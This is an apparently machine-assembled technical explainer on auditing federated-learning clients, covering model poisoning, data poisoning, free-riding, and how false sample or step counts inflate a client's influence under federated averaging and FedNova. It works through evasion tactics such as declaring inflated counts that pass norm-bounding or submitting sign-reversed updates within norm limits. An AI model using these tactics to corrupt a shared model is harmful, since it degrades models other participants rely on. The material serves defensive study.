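# Checking federated clients' reported training to detect poisoned model updates

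## Federated training and what the server cannot see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately and do not share. These parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the model to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

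Leaving the data with the clients protects privacy but also hides the training from the server. A client can send back numbers that did not come from training, or train and then misstate how much work it did. An audit tests whether what a client sent is consistent with the training it claims to have done. How much an audit can catch depends on what happens during a training round and how little of it the server sees.

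### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, a long list of parameters w. Client k holds n_k samples and splits them into batches of B samples. For each batch b it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

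w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the error, or loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. Each change is a local step, and one full pass over the client's data is an epoch. A client with n_k samples and batch size B takes E · n_k / B local steps in E epochs. With 1,000 samples in batches of 50, one epoch is 20 steps and five epochs are 100. Halving the batch size doubles both figures, so calculating the number of steps from the number of epochs also requires the sample count and the batch size.

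When the client finishes training, it returns its update, usually the difference between its final model and the model it received. Clients send the difference because the server already has the starting model and because the difference tends to become mostly zeros as training converges (Gafni, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning*). In a simpler variant, the client sends a single gradient and the server takes the step. Either way, the server averages the updates, weighting each client in proportion to its number of samples, adds the average to the old model and starts the next round.

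Running many local steps per round greatly reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues spread the MNIST images of handwritten digits evenly over 100 clients, 600 images each, and counted the rounds a small image network needed to reach 99% accuracy. It needed 626 rounds with one step per round, but only 20 when clients trained for five epochs in batches of ten, which is 300 steps per round. But the server then receives only the sum of each client's 300 successive changes.

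The client sends its update along with its reported work, which is whatever it says about its own training, such as the number of samples, local steps, epochs or settings. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones. The server sends each phone a plan that specifies how to batch the data and how many epochs to run. The phone sends back its update and a number n, the weight of that update. In the paper's pseudo-code, n is the number of batches, whereas McMahan and colleagues weight by samples. The symbol E also varies. It means epochs in McMahan and colleagues and single steps in Gafni and colleagues, so "E = 5" from the client with 1,000 samples could mean 100 steps or five. An auditor has to know which definitions apply before calling a report false.

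The server has the model it sent out, the settings it prescribed, the update and the report. It does not have the samples, their labels, the order of the batches or any of the intermediate models, and the report comes from the client being checked.

### Model poisoning, data poisoning and free-riding

A client that commits model poisoning alters or fabricates its update to harm the shared model. In the attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues designed, the client adjusts the parameters to increase the error on good data, then scales the resulting update down until it is small enough to pass the server's filter. The server therefore receives an update that the prescribed training did not produce.

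In data poisoning, the client follows every step of the training procedure as instructed, with the right batch size and learning rate, but trains on data that someone has altered to do harm. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of photographs of green cars that carry a small visual mark and the label "bird". A model trained on them learns to connect the mark with birds, and the attacker can later add the mark to any green car to try to get it classified as a bird.

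Altered data produce an altered update, so the survey treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. It conjectures that controlling the update directly is a strictly stronger attack. Measurements by Shejwalkar and colleagues are consistent with this. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by only 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. They nevertheless conclude that, with simple defences in place, attackers who control even 1% of clients lower accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. They also consider model poisoning unlikely among banks or hospitals that have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally.

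A free-rider wants the finished model, or a reward for helping to build it, without doing the training. Small, exclusive collaborations look safe from poisoning, but Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, worry about free-riding there because the data are scarce and the model is valuable. Their simplest free-rider sends back the model it received, an update of zero. They prove that training still converges, on average, to the model the honest clients would have reached, although the result varies more when the free-rider declares more samples. An update of zero is easy to spot, so they also study free-riders that add random noise.

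In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) describe a more convincing fake update, which the free-rider makes by subtracting one of the last two shared models from the other. In their setting, where clients send gradients, the result equals the average of all clients' gradients from the previous round, multiplied by the server's learning rate. If that rate is 1, the fake update is exactly the previous round's average. The survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) describes another free-rider, which trains on a small dataset but claims to use a large one, so its update comes from real training but its reported dataset size is false.

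An audit checks whether the training a client claims to have done produced the update it sent. Model poisoners and free-riders have different aims, but both send updates that the claimed training did not produce, whereas a data poisoner sends the actual result of that training.

### Robust aggregation and secure aggregation

The usual defence against poisoning is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. A trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. A median keeps the middle value. Norm-bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a set length, and rules such as Krum select whole updates and discard the others. None of these rules uses information about how a client trained. They can reduce accuracy when clients' data differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues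 divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, unevenly among 1,000 clients and reported 86.6% accuracy for both plain averaging and the trimmed mean, but 46.9% for Krum.

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and their mask is 40, the server receives 43 and −35, which still add up to 8. The server learns only the sum of the updates and the sum of the sample counts, not any single client's values.

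A server that has only the sum of the clients' updates cannot take their median or look for outliers, and *CQSA* (2026) identifies this as a limit on detecting misbehaving clients. For the same reason, an auditor must check an individual update before it is added to the sum or use a method that works on hidden values.

### Could the claimed training have produced this update?

This audit question has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the auditor tries to show that no dataset could have produced the update from the starting model with the claimed training (for example, 20 steps in batches of 50). This needs no access to the client's data, but it misses any fabricated update that some possible dataset could have produced. In the strong form, the client first fixes its actual data with a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that prevents later substitution, and the auditor checks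 whether training on those data gives the update. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the strong form, with an auditing method that repeats selected training steps without exposing the data.

Both differ from checking whether an update resembles those of other clients, which is how most robust aggregation works. A fake update can pass that check. The recycled average of Lin and colleagues, for example, is built from other clients' work and so looks much like theirs. Cruder fakes can pass too. In one of their experiments, a single free-rider among 100 clients sent small random numbers. The server used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild typical inputs, and flagged updates that it rebuilt badly. The autoencoder rebuilt the free-rider's update better than any honest client's. Lin and colleagues suspect that the random numbers varied so little that they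 were easy to memorise. A more elaborate detector caught the random numbers but missed the recycled average when the server's learning rate was small.

Comparing clients' updates can also make honest clients look suspicious. A phone whose owner writes in a minority language can train faithfully and still return an update far from the rest. *FL-OA* (2026) gives such differences between clients' data as the reason existing defences struggle to tell malicious updates from benign ones, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a long tail of unusual users may look like noise. An audit of how an update was produced would accept the phone's update. It would also accept an update trained faithfully on poisoned data, which a comparison with other clients might catch, so Su and colleagues leave data poisoning to robust aggregation and similar defences.

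### Completeness and soundness

Completeness and soundness describe how good an audit is. An audit is complete if an honest client always passes, and sound if an update that the claimed training did not produce always fails.

Completeness and soundness are each trivial to achieve alone. An audit that accepts every update is complete, because it never rejects an honest client, but it detects no attacks. Rejecting every update makes an audit sound, since no false update gets through, but leaves the server with nothing to average. Deciding by coin toss accepts half of the honest updates and rejects half of the false ones, which is just as useless because the verdict doesn't depend on what the client did. A claim that an audit catches every attack therefore means little without its false rejection rate, the share of honest updates that it rejects.

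Even a low false rejection rate matters because there are so many honest clients. Bonawitz and colleagues report that a round on Google's system involves a few hundred phones and that one Gboard model needed 3,000 rounds. With 300 phones per round, a false rejection rate of 1% would discard three honest updates per round and 9,000 over the whole training. If one client in 10,000 is a model poisoner, as in the FEMNIST experiment above, the audit would flag about 100 honest clients for every poisoner it checked.

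Soundness concerns only the client's claim about its training, so an update that passes a sound audit can still be harmful. An audit that checks only whether some dataset could have produced the update cannot be sound, because it accepts a fabricated update whenever such a dataset exists.

### Four test clients

We can compare audits more easily with four hypothetical clients, each of which holds 1,000 samples and trains in batches of 50. The server requests one epoch, which is 20 steps, and has each client report how many steps it took.

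| Client | What it does | Steps it reports | Did the claimed training produce the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reporter | Takes ten steps on its own data | 1 | No |
| Fabricator | Takes no steps and invents an update | 20 | No |
| Mislabelled-data client | Takes 20 steps, as instructed, on data with wrong labels | 20 | Yes |
| Slow client | Stops halfway because its device is slow | 10 | Yes |

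A complete and sound audit rejects the under-reporter and the fabricator and accepts the other two. Under-reporting can do harm because some servers divide each update by its reported number of steps, so a client that reports fewer steps than it ran gains influence.

An audit that checks only whether an update came from the reported training is right to accept the client with mislabelled data, even if the labels harm the model. The mislabelling may also be accidental. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* mentions users who mark an app's recommendation as irrelevant by mistake. The audit cannot distinguish such mistakes from an attack.

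The most common problem a server will meet is a slow client. In Google's system, an average of 6% to 10% of phones dropped out of a round because of computing errors, network failures or a change in the phone's state, such as its owner picking it up. In the logs for one group of phones, 75% of training sessions ended in an accepted update, 22% finished too late for the server to accept the result, and 2% broke off early. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) reports that implementations of federated averaging commonly discard devices that do not complete their prescribed epochs. The paper's own algorithm, FedProx, accepts the partial work instead.

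If the slow client and the under-reporter held the same data and processed the same ten batches, they would send identical updates and differ only in their reports. Detection therefore depends on what clients report as well as on the test. A server that lets clients stop early but assumes each ran 20 steps will find that the slow client's update does not fit, and will reject an honest client that never claimed to have run 20 steps.

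## How reported work enters the average, and what a false report does

In federated averaging, the server weights each update by the client's declared sample count, and some later algorithms also use the reported number of local steps. A client can therefore change its influence on the shared model by misreporting these numbers, without changing its update.

### Weighting by declared samples

Let Δ_k be client k's update and n_k the number of samples it declares. Federated averaging changes the shared model w by a weighted sum:

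w ← w + Σ p_k Δ_k, where p_k = n_k / Σ n_j

Gafni and colleagues use the same weights in the server's goal, which they write as the sum of the clients' average losses, each multiplied by p_k. That sum equals the average loss over all samples, so an image counts equally whether its client has ten images or 10,000. The weights also have a statistical justification, because training on more samples leaves less chance error in the result. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that giving larger datasets more weight therefore reduces the error of the combined model.

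Suppose ten clients hold 1,000 samples each. If all are honest, each has a weight of 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. If one declares 9,000, the declared total rises to 18,000. That client's weight becomes 9,000/18,000, or half, and each of the others drops to 1,000/18,000, about 0.056. To get a share s of the total weight, a client has to declare s/(1 − s) times as many samples as all the others together. Here that means 81,000 samples for 90% of the weight and 891,000 for 99%.

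Inventing these samples costs the client nothing. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, note that the server has neither the authority nor an effective means to check dataset sizes. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for clients that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction.)

### FedNova and the number of local steps

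Clients that follow instructions can take very different numbers of training steps because they hold different amounts of data or, if the round has a time limit, because some devices are faster. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) that when step counts differ, plain federated averaging optimizes a different objective from the intended one.

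The problem comes from what an update contains. If client k takes τ_k local steps with learning rate η, and its average gradient over those steps is g_k, its update is

Δ_k = −η τ_k g_k

Federated averaging multiplies this by p_k, so the client's average gradient enters the sum with weight p_k τ_k. Taking more steps increases a client's weight, whatever its share of the data. When all clients run the same number of epochs with the same batch size, τ_k is proportional to n_k, so the weight grows with the square of the sample count, and a client with three times as much data as another gets nine times the weight.

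Wang and colleagues work out the effect of unequal step counts in a simple case, with quadratic losses and a small learning rate. For example, a model might have one parameter and two clients of equal weight, one whose loss is lowest at 0 and the other at 1. The average of the two losses is lowest at 0.5. If the first client takes one step per round and the second takes nine, federated averaging settles at 0.9, and more rounds do not correct the error.

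Their algorithm, FedNova (short for federated normalised averaging), divides each update by its step count before averaging:

w ← w + τ_eff · Σ p_k Δ_k / τ_k, where τ_eff = Σ p_k τ_k

The division leaves each client's average change per step, so a fast client no longer outweighs a slow one. The effective step count τ_eff then scales the result back up, because otherwise the shared model would move only about one step's length per round. If all clients take the same number of steps, the step counts cancel and FedNova reduces to federated averaging.

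The correction improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 16 clients and had each train for two epochs per round, so the number of steps ranged from 16 to 408. After 100 rounds, federated averaging reached 60.7% accuracy and FedNova reached 66.3%. When clients ran a random two to five epochs, federated averaging reached 64.2% and FedNova 73.2%.

The divisor a FedNova client reports is not always its step count. Many clients train with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones, and the correct divisor is then larger than the step count. With a momentum of 0.9, ten steps give a divisor of 41.4, so an auditor who mistook the divisor for a step count would think an honest client had exaggerated its work fourfold. In one open implementation, decent-bench's *Source code for decent_bench.algorithms.federated._fed_nova*, each client computes its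 divisor and uploads it separately from the update, and the server checks only that the number is positive. That is reasonable in a benchmarking library, where the clients are simulated, but it would not protect a deployed system.

### What one false step count does

Take ten clients with equal weights of 0.1, each of which takes ten steps. If all report honestly, τ_eff is 10, and FedNova multiplies every update by 10/10 = 1. Now let one client report r steps instead. The effective step count becomes

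τ_eff = 0.1 × (9 × 10 + r) = 9 + r/10

FedNova multiplies the false reporter's update by τ_eff/r and every other update by τ_eff/10.

| Steps the client reports | τ_eff | Multiplier on its own update | Multiplier on each other update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| 10 (the truth) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

Reporting one step raises the client's influence 9.1-fold and gives it 53% of the total, more than the other nine clients combined. The gain grows with the number of steps in a round. If 100 equally weighted clients each take 300 steps, as in the MNIST experiment of McMahan and colleagues, a client that reports one step multiplies its influence by 297. The gain can be larger still if the server accepts any positive number. In the ten-client example, a report of 0.01 steps multiplies the client's update by about 900.

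The client that over-reports, claiming 100 steps, reduces its own influence to 0.19 of the honest value. Its report also raises τ_eff, which nearly doubles every other client's influence. A report of 1,000 steps would multiply each honest update by 10.9. This amounts to raising the server's learning rate, and too high a learning rate can stop a model from converging. A free-rider that exaggerates its work to look diligent could do this damage unintentionally.

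False sample and step counts also compound. If the client in the example declares 9,000 samples and one step, its weight is 0.5 and τ_eff is 5.5, so its update enters the sum with a coefficient of 2.75 instead of 0.1, a 27.5-fold increase.

A client could get the same increase by multiplying its update by 27.5, but then norm-bounding would shrink it. A false report doesn't change the update's length, so a filter that measures updates as they arrive won't flag it. A server that combines FedNova with norm-bounding should therefore apply the limit after it has divided and weighted the updates.

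These step-count figures are calculated, not measured. Published experiments on false reports mainly cover sample counts, and nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy a FedNova model loses when a client reports a false step count.

### Experiments with false sample counts

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tested attackers who greatly overstate their sample counts. In one experiment, 100 clients shared the 60,000 MNIST training images very unevenly, and a single attacker declared 10 million samples. In another, 10% of the clients declared a million each. The attackers either sent back the negative of the server's model or trained on images with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. When the server used the declared counts as given, accuracy fell below that of random guessing, even with a median or trimmed mean instead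 of the plain average.

The median fails because the server weights it by sample count too. A weighted median counts each client's value once for every sample the client declares, so a client with more than half the weight always supplies the middle value. An attacker that declares 10 million samples against 60,000 real ones has over 99% of the weight.

A server might notice a phone that claims 10 million samples, but smaller lies also work. In the attack on news recommendation described in *UA-FedRec* (2022), malicious clients declare their average sample count plus up to four standard deviations. In one of the paper's two datasets, honest clients hold 3.14 samples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.00 and a maximum of 62. A malicious client could therefore declare about 15 samples, nearly five times the average but far below the largest honest count. The paper also tests inflated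 counts on MNIST, combined with an attack that hides small distortions in average-looking updates. Accuracy fell further as the declared counts grew, under both norm-bounding and a count-weighted median.

A client that trains properly can still harm the shared model by overstating how much data it has. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one client report three times its real amount of data, in rounds of ten clients drawn from 100. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 2.58 percentage points for federated averaging and by between 3.2 and 3.79 points for three other algorithms. The clients' data differed, so the extra weight pulled the shared model towards one client's unusual mix of images.

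Shi and colleagues studied false reports of dataset size that look normal to the server. Their attackers hold 100 images each but declare about as many as the honest clients, which hold 2,500. With eight attackers among 20 clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 20% under two robust rules, Multi-Krum and FABA, while flipped labels or sign-reversed updates lowered it by only 2% to 5%. With ten attackers, accuracy under both rules ended near 20%. The median and Zeno, a rule that scores updates on a small clean dataset, lost less accuracy but still finished 10% below the run without attackers. Some of this loss may come from having less data, since the 20 clients hold 26,000 images in total when half are attackers, compared with 50,000 when all are honest.

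### Ignoring or capping sample counts

The simplest remedy is to give every client the same weight, so that reported sample counts, true or false, have no effect. If one of ten clients really holds 9,000 samples and the others 1,000 each, its weight drops from 50% to 10%, and each of its samples counts one-ninth as much as another client's. In Yi and colleagues' tests on three datasets without any attack, rules that ignore sample counts were consistently less accurate than rules that use them. Portnoy and colleagues found the same, with the largest loss under the median, but they consider equal weights viable where clients hold similar amounts of data.

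Equal weights also don't protect against the attack of Shi and colleagues, because those attackers wanted the weight of an ordinary client and would now get it without lying.

Portnoy and colleagues instead propose capping the sample counts that clients report. The server assumes that at most a fraction α of clients are malicious and limits the share of the total weight that any such fraction may hold to α*. It then picks the highest cap that satisfies this limit and lowers every larger count to the cap. In their experiments, α was 10% and α* was 50%. With the cap, the median and trimmed mean withstood the attackers that had declared millions of samples, and when all clients were honest, the cap barely reduced accuracy.

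In the ten-client example, α = 10% means one client, and the highest cap that keeps one client to half of the weight is exactly 9,000. The cap therefore does not reduce the count of the client that declares 9,000 samples, which would still control half of the result under a plain average. Portnoy and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their cap can do slightly worse than equal weights. Lowering α* to 20% brings the cap down to 2,250, which limits a client that falsely declares 9,000 samples to a fifth of the weight, but does the same to an honest client that has 9,000. Yi and colleagues tested this cap under attack and found its accuracy stable but below the best achievable, partly because it also cut honest clients' counts. The spread of honest counts in *UA-FedRec* makes any cap hard to set, since one low enough to stop a client from claiming 15 samples would also cut the client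 that has 62.

### Checking sample counts against other information

Some methods keep the declared count but make a large count harder to exploit. An update from more samples contains less chance variation, so it should lie closer to the other updates. FedRA, by Yi and colleagues, scores each update by its distance from the rest and applies a stricter standard to clients that declare more samples. Under its formula, the update from a client that declares 9,000 samples should lie about 25% closer to an update from 1,000 samples than another update from 1,000 samples would. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) similarly sets a tighter threshold for clients that declare more. However, its convergence guarantee requires attackers to hold only a small share of all samples. Portnoy and colleagues object that no server can rely on such a limit when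 attackers declare their own counts.

FedRA's formula also assumes that honest clients draw their samples from the same distribution. A hospital with many patients and an unusual population breaks that assumption, and its update is far from the others however much data it has. Declaring the true amount of data then counts against the hospital, which might do better to understate it.

Wu and colleagues' method, FedDua, has the server estimate a client's amount of data from what the client uploads, an early form of testing a claim against the update. When the amount of data was exaggerated threefold, accuracy stayed close to its level under honest reporting, and the method added less than 10% to the client's computation. The estimate divides the update by the client's average gradient, among other things, but the client supplies that gradient too. Halving the gradient would double the estimate,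 and the experiments did not include a client that falsified both its amount of data and its gradient.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) replaces weights based on sample counts with weights the server learns during training. Its method, FedLAW, uses each client's reported loss, which a client can also falsify. In the paper's test of this, 40% of 200 clients sent nearly reversed updates and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. Their weights still fell almost to zero, by about round 28 instead of round 22. This is encouraging, but these attackers were easy to recognise from the direction of their updates. A client that trains properly and reports a low loss to gain weight would be a harder test.

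### Assigning or bounding the number of steps

A server can avoid step reports by assigning every client the same number of steps. Plain federated averaging then has no bias for FedNova to correct. But Wang and colleagues point out that fast clients sit idle until the slowest finishes, which can lengthen training considerably. If the server doesn't wait, it loses the slow clients' data, and the model may work less well for their owners.

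The server could also assign each client a number of steps to suit its speed and divide its update by that number, whatever the client reports. This removes the gain from a false report but penalises honest clients that fall short. If the slow client stops after 10 of its 20 assigned steps, dividing by 20 gives it half the influence it should have. A client can also still gain influence by secretly running 100 steps instead of 20, which makes its update larger.

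A milder option is to accept reports but set a minimum. In the ten-client example, if the server treats any report below five steps as five, the most a client can gain by under-reporting falls from 9.1-fold to 1.9-fold. However, an honest device that completed only two steps then gets two-fifths of the influence it should have.

The server can also rescale the updates without using any step count. *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024) has the server scale every uploaded vector to the same length before averaging, so a client gains nothing by reporting a false step count or inflating its update. But when the shared model already fits a client's data well, an honest update is short and mostly noise, and rescaling gives that noise as much influence as another client's substantial correction. The method also keeps a weight for each client, so false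 sample counts can still skew the average if the server sets those weights from the counts clients declare.

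## What a claimed number of steps implies about the update

A server that uses reported step counts can at least check whether each count is possible given the client's update. One local step can move the model only a limited distance, so a client that claims few steps should not return a large update. The check needs only the update, the reported count and the training settings.

Honest clients can report different step counts when the training method lets each client decide when to stop. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) introduces FedStop, which ends a client's training once another epoch would reduce the loss too little to justify moving further from the shared model. Clients could run between one and 20 epochs, and averaged 2.5 on an uneven split of CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on FEMNIST. The server divides each update by the step count the client returns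 with it, as FedNova does.

### The limit for plain gradient steps

The norm of an update, written ‖Δ‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A plain gradient step on a batch with gradient g has length η‖g‖. Suppose the server also tells clients to clip their gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than G to length G. No step is then longer than ηG. The straight-line distance between two points never exceeds the length of a path between them, so after τ steps

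‖Δ‖ ≤ η‖g₁‖ + η‖g₂‖ + … + η‖g_τ‖ ≤ ητG

With η = 0.01, G = 1 and τ = 50, the norm of the update can be at most ητG = 0.5. If a client claims 50 steps and returns an update of norm 0.6, the claim is false whatever data the client holds.

An honest client that follows the settings always passes, so the audit is complete. The inequality holds for any sequence of clipped gradients, so the client's data, hardware and batch order make no difference. The limit does need a small margin for rounding error. If clients report epochs, the server must also round the steps per epoch up. For example, 1,010 samples in batches of 50 make 21 steps, because the last ten samples form their own batch. A client that adds random noise to its clipped gradients for privacy can honestly exceed the limit, so the server would have to allow for that noise.

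Without clipping, the limit is not guaranteed. *FedLNS* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated language models, gives the same limit for a single step but assumes a bound on honest gradients. A server that guesses G may reject an honest client whose unusual data produce longer gradients. Enforcing a clip at a low G changes training, while a high G makes the limit very loose. Of the five main settings in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, only the one that trains on Shakespeare's plays uses clipping. Its clip of 10 and learning rate of 1.47 allow a single step to move the model by up to 14.7.

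### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

The limit depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. With momentum, the client keeps a running vector v, which starts at zero. At each step it replaces v with μv + g and changes the parameters by −ηv. After t steps, v can be as long as G(1 + μ + … + μ^(t−1)), and adding up these lengths over all τ steps gives

‖Δ‖ ≤ ηG · [τ − μ(1 − μ^τ)/(1 − μ)] / (1 − μ)

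For μ = 0.9 and τ = 50, the factor multiplying ηG is about 410, so the limit on the update's norm rises from 0.5 to 4.1. An update of norm 4 is therefore possible after 50 steps with momentum but not after 50 plain steps.

Even "momentum 0.9" does not fully specify the limit. Some clients keep v from one round to the next, so v may already have length G/(1 − μ) when the round starts. Some software multiplies each new gradient by 1 − μ before adding it to v, which makes every step a tenth as long.

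| Settings (η = 0.01, G = 1, τ = 50) | Limit on the update's norm |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 0.50 |
| Momentum 0.9, reset each round | 4.10 |
| Momentum 0.9, carried over between rounds | 5.00 |
| Momentum 0.9, reset each round, new gradients multiplied by 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Plain steps with weight decay 0.0005, starting model of norm 100 | 0.525 |

An auditor that assumes plain steps could therefore reject honest clients that use momentum. But if clients may choose and report their own optimiser, an attacker can claim to use momentum and send an update eight times as large.

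Weight decay, in the last row, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing large. If the client shrinks them by a fraction ηδ per step, separately from the clipped gradient, the limit becomes ητ(G + δR), where R is the norm of the model at the start of the round. The server knows R because it sent that model. In the example, the correction is only 5%.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs a different limit. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Doubling every gradient leaves the result almost unchanged, so clipping no longer limits how far the model moves. But with Adam's usual averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.999, a single parameter can move by at most about 7.3η per step. For a model with d parameters, this limits the update's norm to 7.3ητ√d. With a million parameters, a learning rate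 of 0.001 and 50 steps, that is about 360, which is far too high to catch most false updates. The server can catch more of them by checking each parameter separately, since none can have moved by more than about 0.36.

### Why false claims can pass

The limit assumes the worst case, where every gradient has length G and points the same way. Honest training usually stays well below it, so some false claims can pass the check. The gap also tends to widen during training. *DeMAC Towards Detecting Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning System* points out that the main task's gradients become small as the shared model converges. With a fixed G, the limit stays the same.

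Whether the audit catches the under-reporter, the test client that runs ten steps and claims one, depends on its gradients. Its claim limits the update's norm to 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01. If its gradients have norm 0.05, ten steps move the model by at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the client passes. If its gradients all reached the clip and pointed the same way, the update would have norm 0.1 and the client would fail.

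The audit still limits what a client can gain by under-reporting its steps. When the server divides each update by the reported number of steps, no accepted update can have a norm above ηG after the division. The under-reporter above gets ten times its proper influence, but its divided update has norm 0.005, half of what an honest client with large gradients could send.

Claiming more steps raises the limit on the update's norm, so a client that would pass with its true count also passes when it over-reports. A client that claims 1,000 steps instead of 50 can send an update of norm 10 and still pass. The server therefore needs a separate cap on the number of steps a client may claim.

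A client that invents its update only has to keep the update's norm within the limit implied by the number of steps it claims. The fabricator among the test clients claims 20 steps, so it can send any list of numbers with a norm up to 0.2. One such list is an honest client's update with every sign reversed, which has the same norm but moves the model in the opposite direction.

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested H-nobs, a defence that relies mainly on the size of updates. They used a form of federated learning that gives more influence to clients whose data the model fits badly, and added four attackers to the ten honest clients in each round. With H-nobs, the model reached 94.9% accuracy on MNIST both without an attack and when attackers enlarged their updates. When attackers reversed the signs of their updates, accuracy fell to 14.8% in the three of five runs that finished.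 H-nobs does not check step counts, but a step-count limit also ignores the direction of updates.

An update of zero satisfies every upper limit. A minimum norm would catch it, as *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) notes. But honest clients could then fail the audit, because the model may already fit a client's data so well that its gradients almost vanish. A minimum norm would not stop a careful free-rider either. *FRIDA* (2024) lists the norm and standard deviation of updates among existing tests for free-riders, and describes three ways of faking an update that, in theory, stay within the random variation of honest ones.

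### Distance does not reveal the number of steps

A server might hope to replace the loose limit with an estimate, by working out how many steps an update of a given size would normally take. A model with a single parameter w shows why this fails. Let the client's loss be λ(w − w*)²/2, where w* is the best value for its data and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of w*. The gradient is λ(w − w*), so each step multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηλ. After τ steps, the client has covered this fraction of the original distance:

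1 − (1 − ηλ)^τ

With ηλ = 0.1, ten steps cover 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 of the distance to w*. With ηλ = 0.05, twenty steps cover 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Two clients with the same learning rate can therefore return almost the same update even though one takes twice as many steps, if its data has half the curvature. Neither λ nor the distance to w* is available to the server.

Knowing both would help only while the client is still far from w*. At ηλ = 0.1, fifty steps cover 99.5% of the distance and a hundred cover 99.997%, so the second fifty steps hardly change the update. Random variation between batches would easily hide the difference.

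This ambiguity extends beyond the example. An update is −ητ times the average gradient, so doubling the number of steps and halving the average gradient gives the same update. Sun and colleagues prove a similar point about their fairness method, in which each client multiplies its update by a power of its loss. The server cannot tell from the product alone whether a client applied a large weight to a small update or a small weight to a large one.

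In measurements on neural networks, the distance a model moved grew much more slowly than the number of training steps. Xiao and colleagues trained clients with plain gradient steps and recorded how far each model had moved after every epoch. On CIFAR-10, among clients that ran at least four epochs, the first epoch added 0.240 to the average squared distance from the starting model, and the next three added 0.049, 0.043 and 0.040. Taking square roots gives a typical distance of 0.49 after one epoch and 0.61 after four. The model moved only about 25% further in four epochs than in one, although the limit on distance implied by the step count would have risen fourfold. On FEMNIST, the increases also shrank, from 0.208 in the first epoch to 0.058 in the second and 0.028 in the sixth.

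The limit overestimates the distance partly because successive epochs move the model in different directions. A person who walks three metres east and four metres north covers seven metres but ends up five metres away. When movements are at right angles, the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the distance between start and end. In Xiao and colleagues' data, the squared lengths of the epochs' movements nearly added up to the final squared distance, with a median sum of 96% of it on CIFAR-10 and 94% on FEMNIST.

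Even a tight clip would miss many false reports under these conditions. Suppose G were low enough that the limit for one epoch equalled the typical CIFAR-10 distance of 0.49, and that training somehow continued as before. A client that ran four epochs and claimed one would fail, since its distance of 0.61 exceeds 0.49. If it claimed two, its limit would be 0.98 and it would pass.

A sharper test would use the client's gradient at the starting model. In its analysis of honest clients, *FedLNS* proves that when each step uses all of the client's data, the average gradient over τ steps lies within LηG(τ − 1)/2 of the starting gradient, where L limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves. For τ = 1 the margin is zero, so a client that claims one step must return exactly −η times its starting gradient. This test would catch the under-reporter that passed above. If the starting gradient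 has norm 0.05, one step has length 0.0005, and ten steps in roughly the same direction would give an update about ten times as long.

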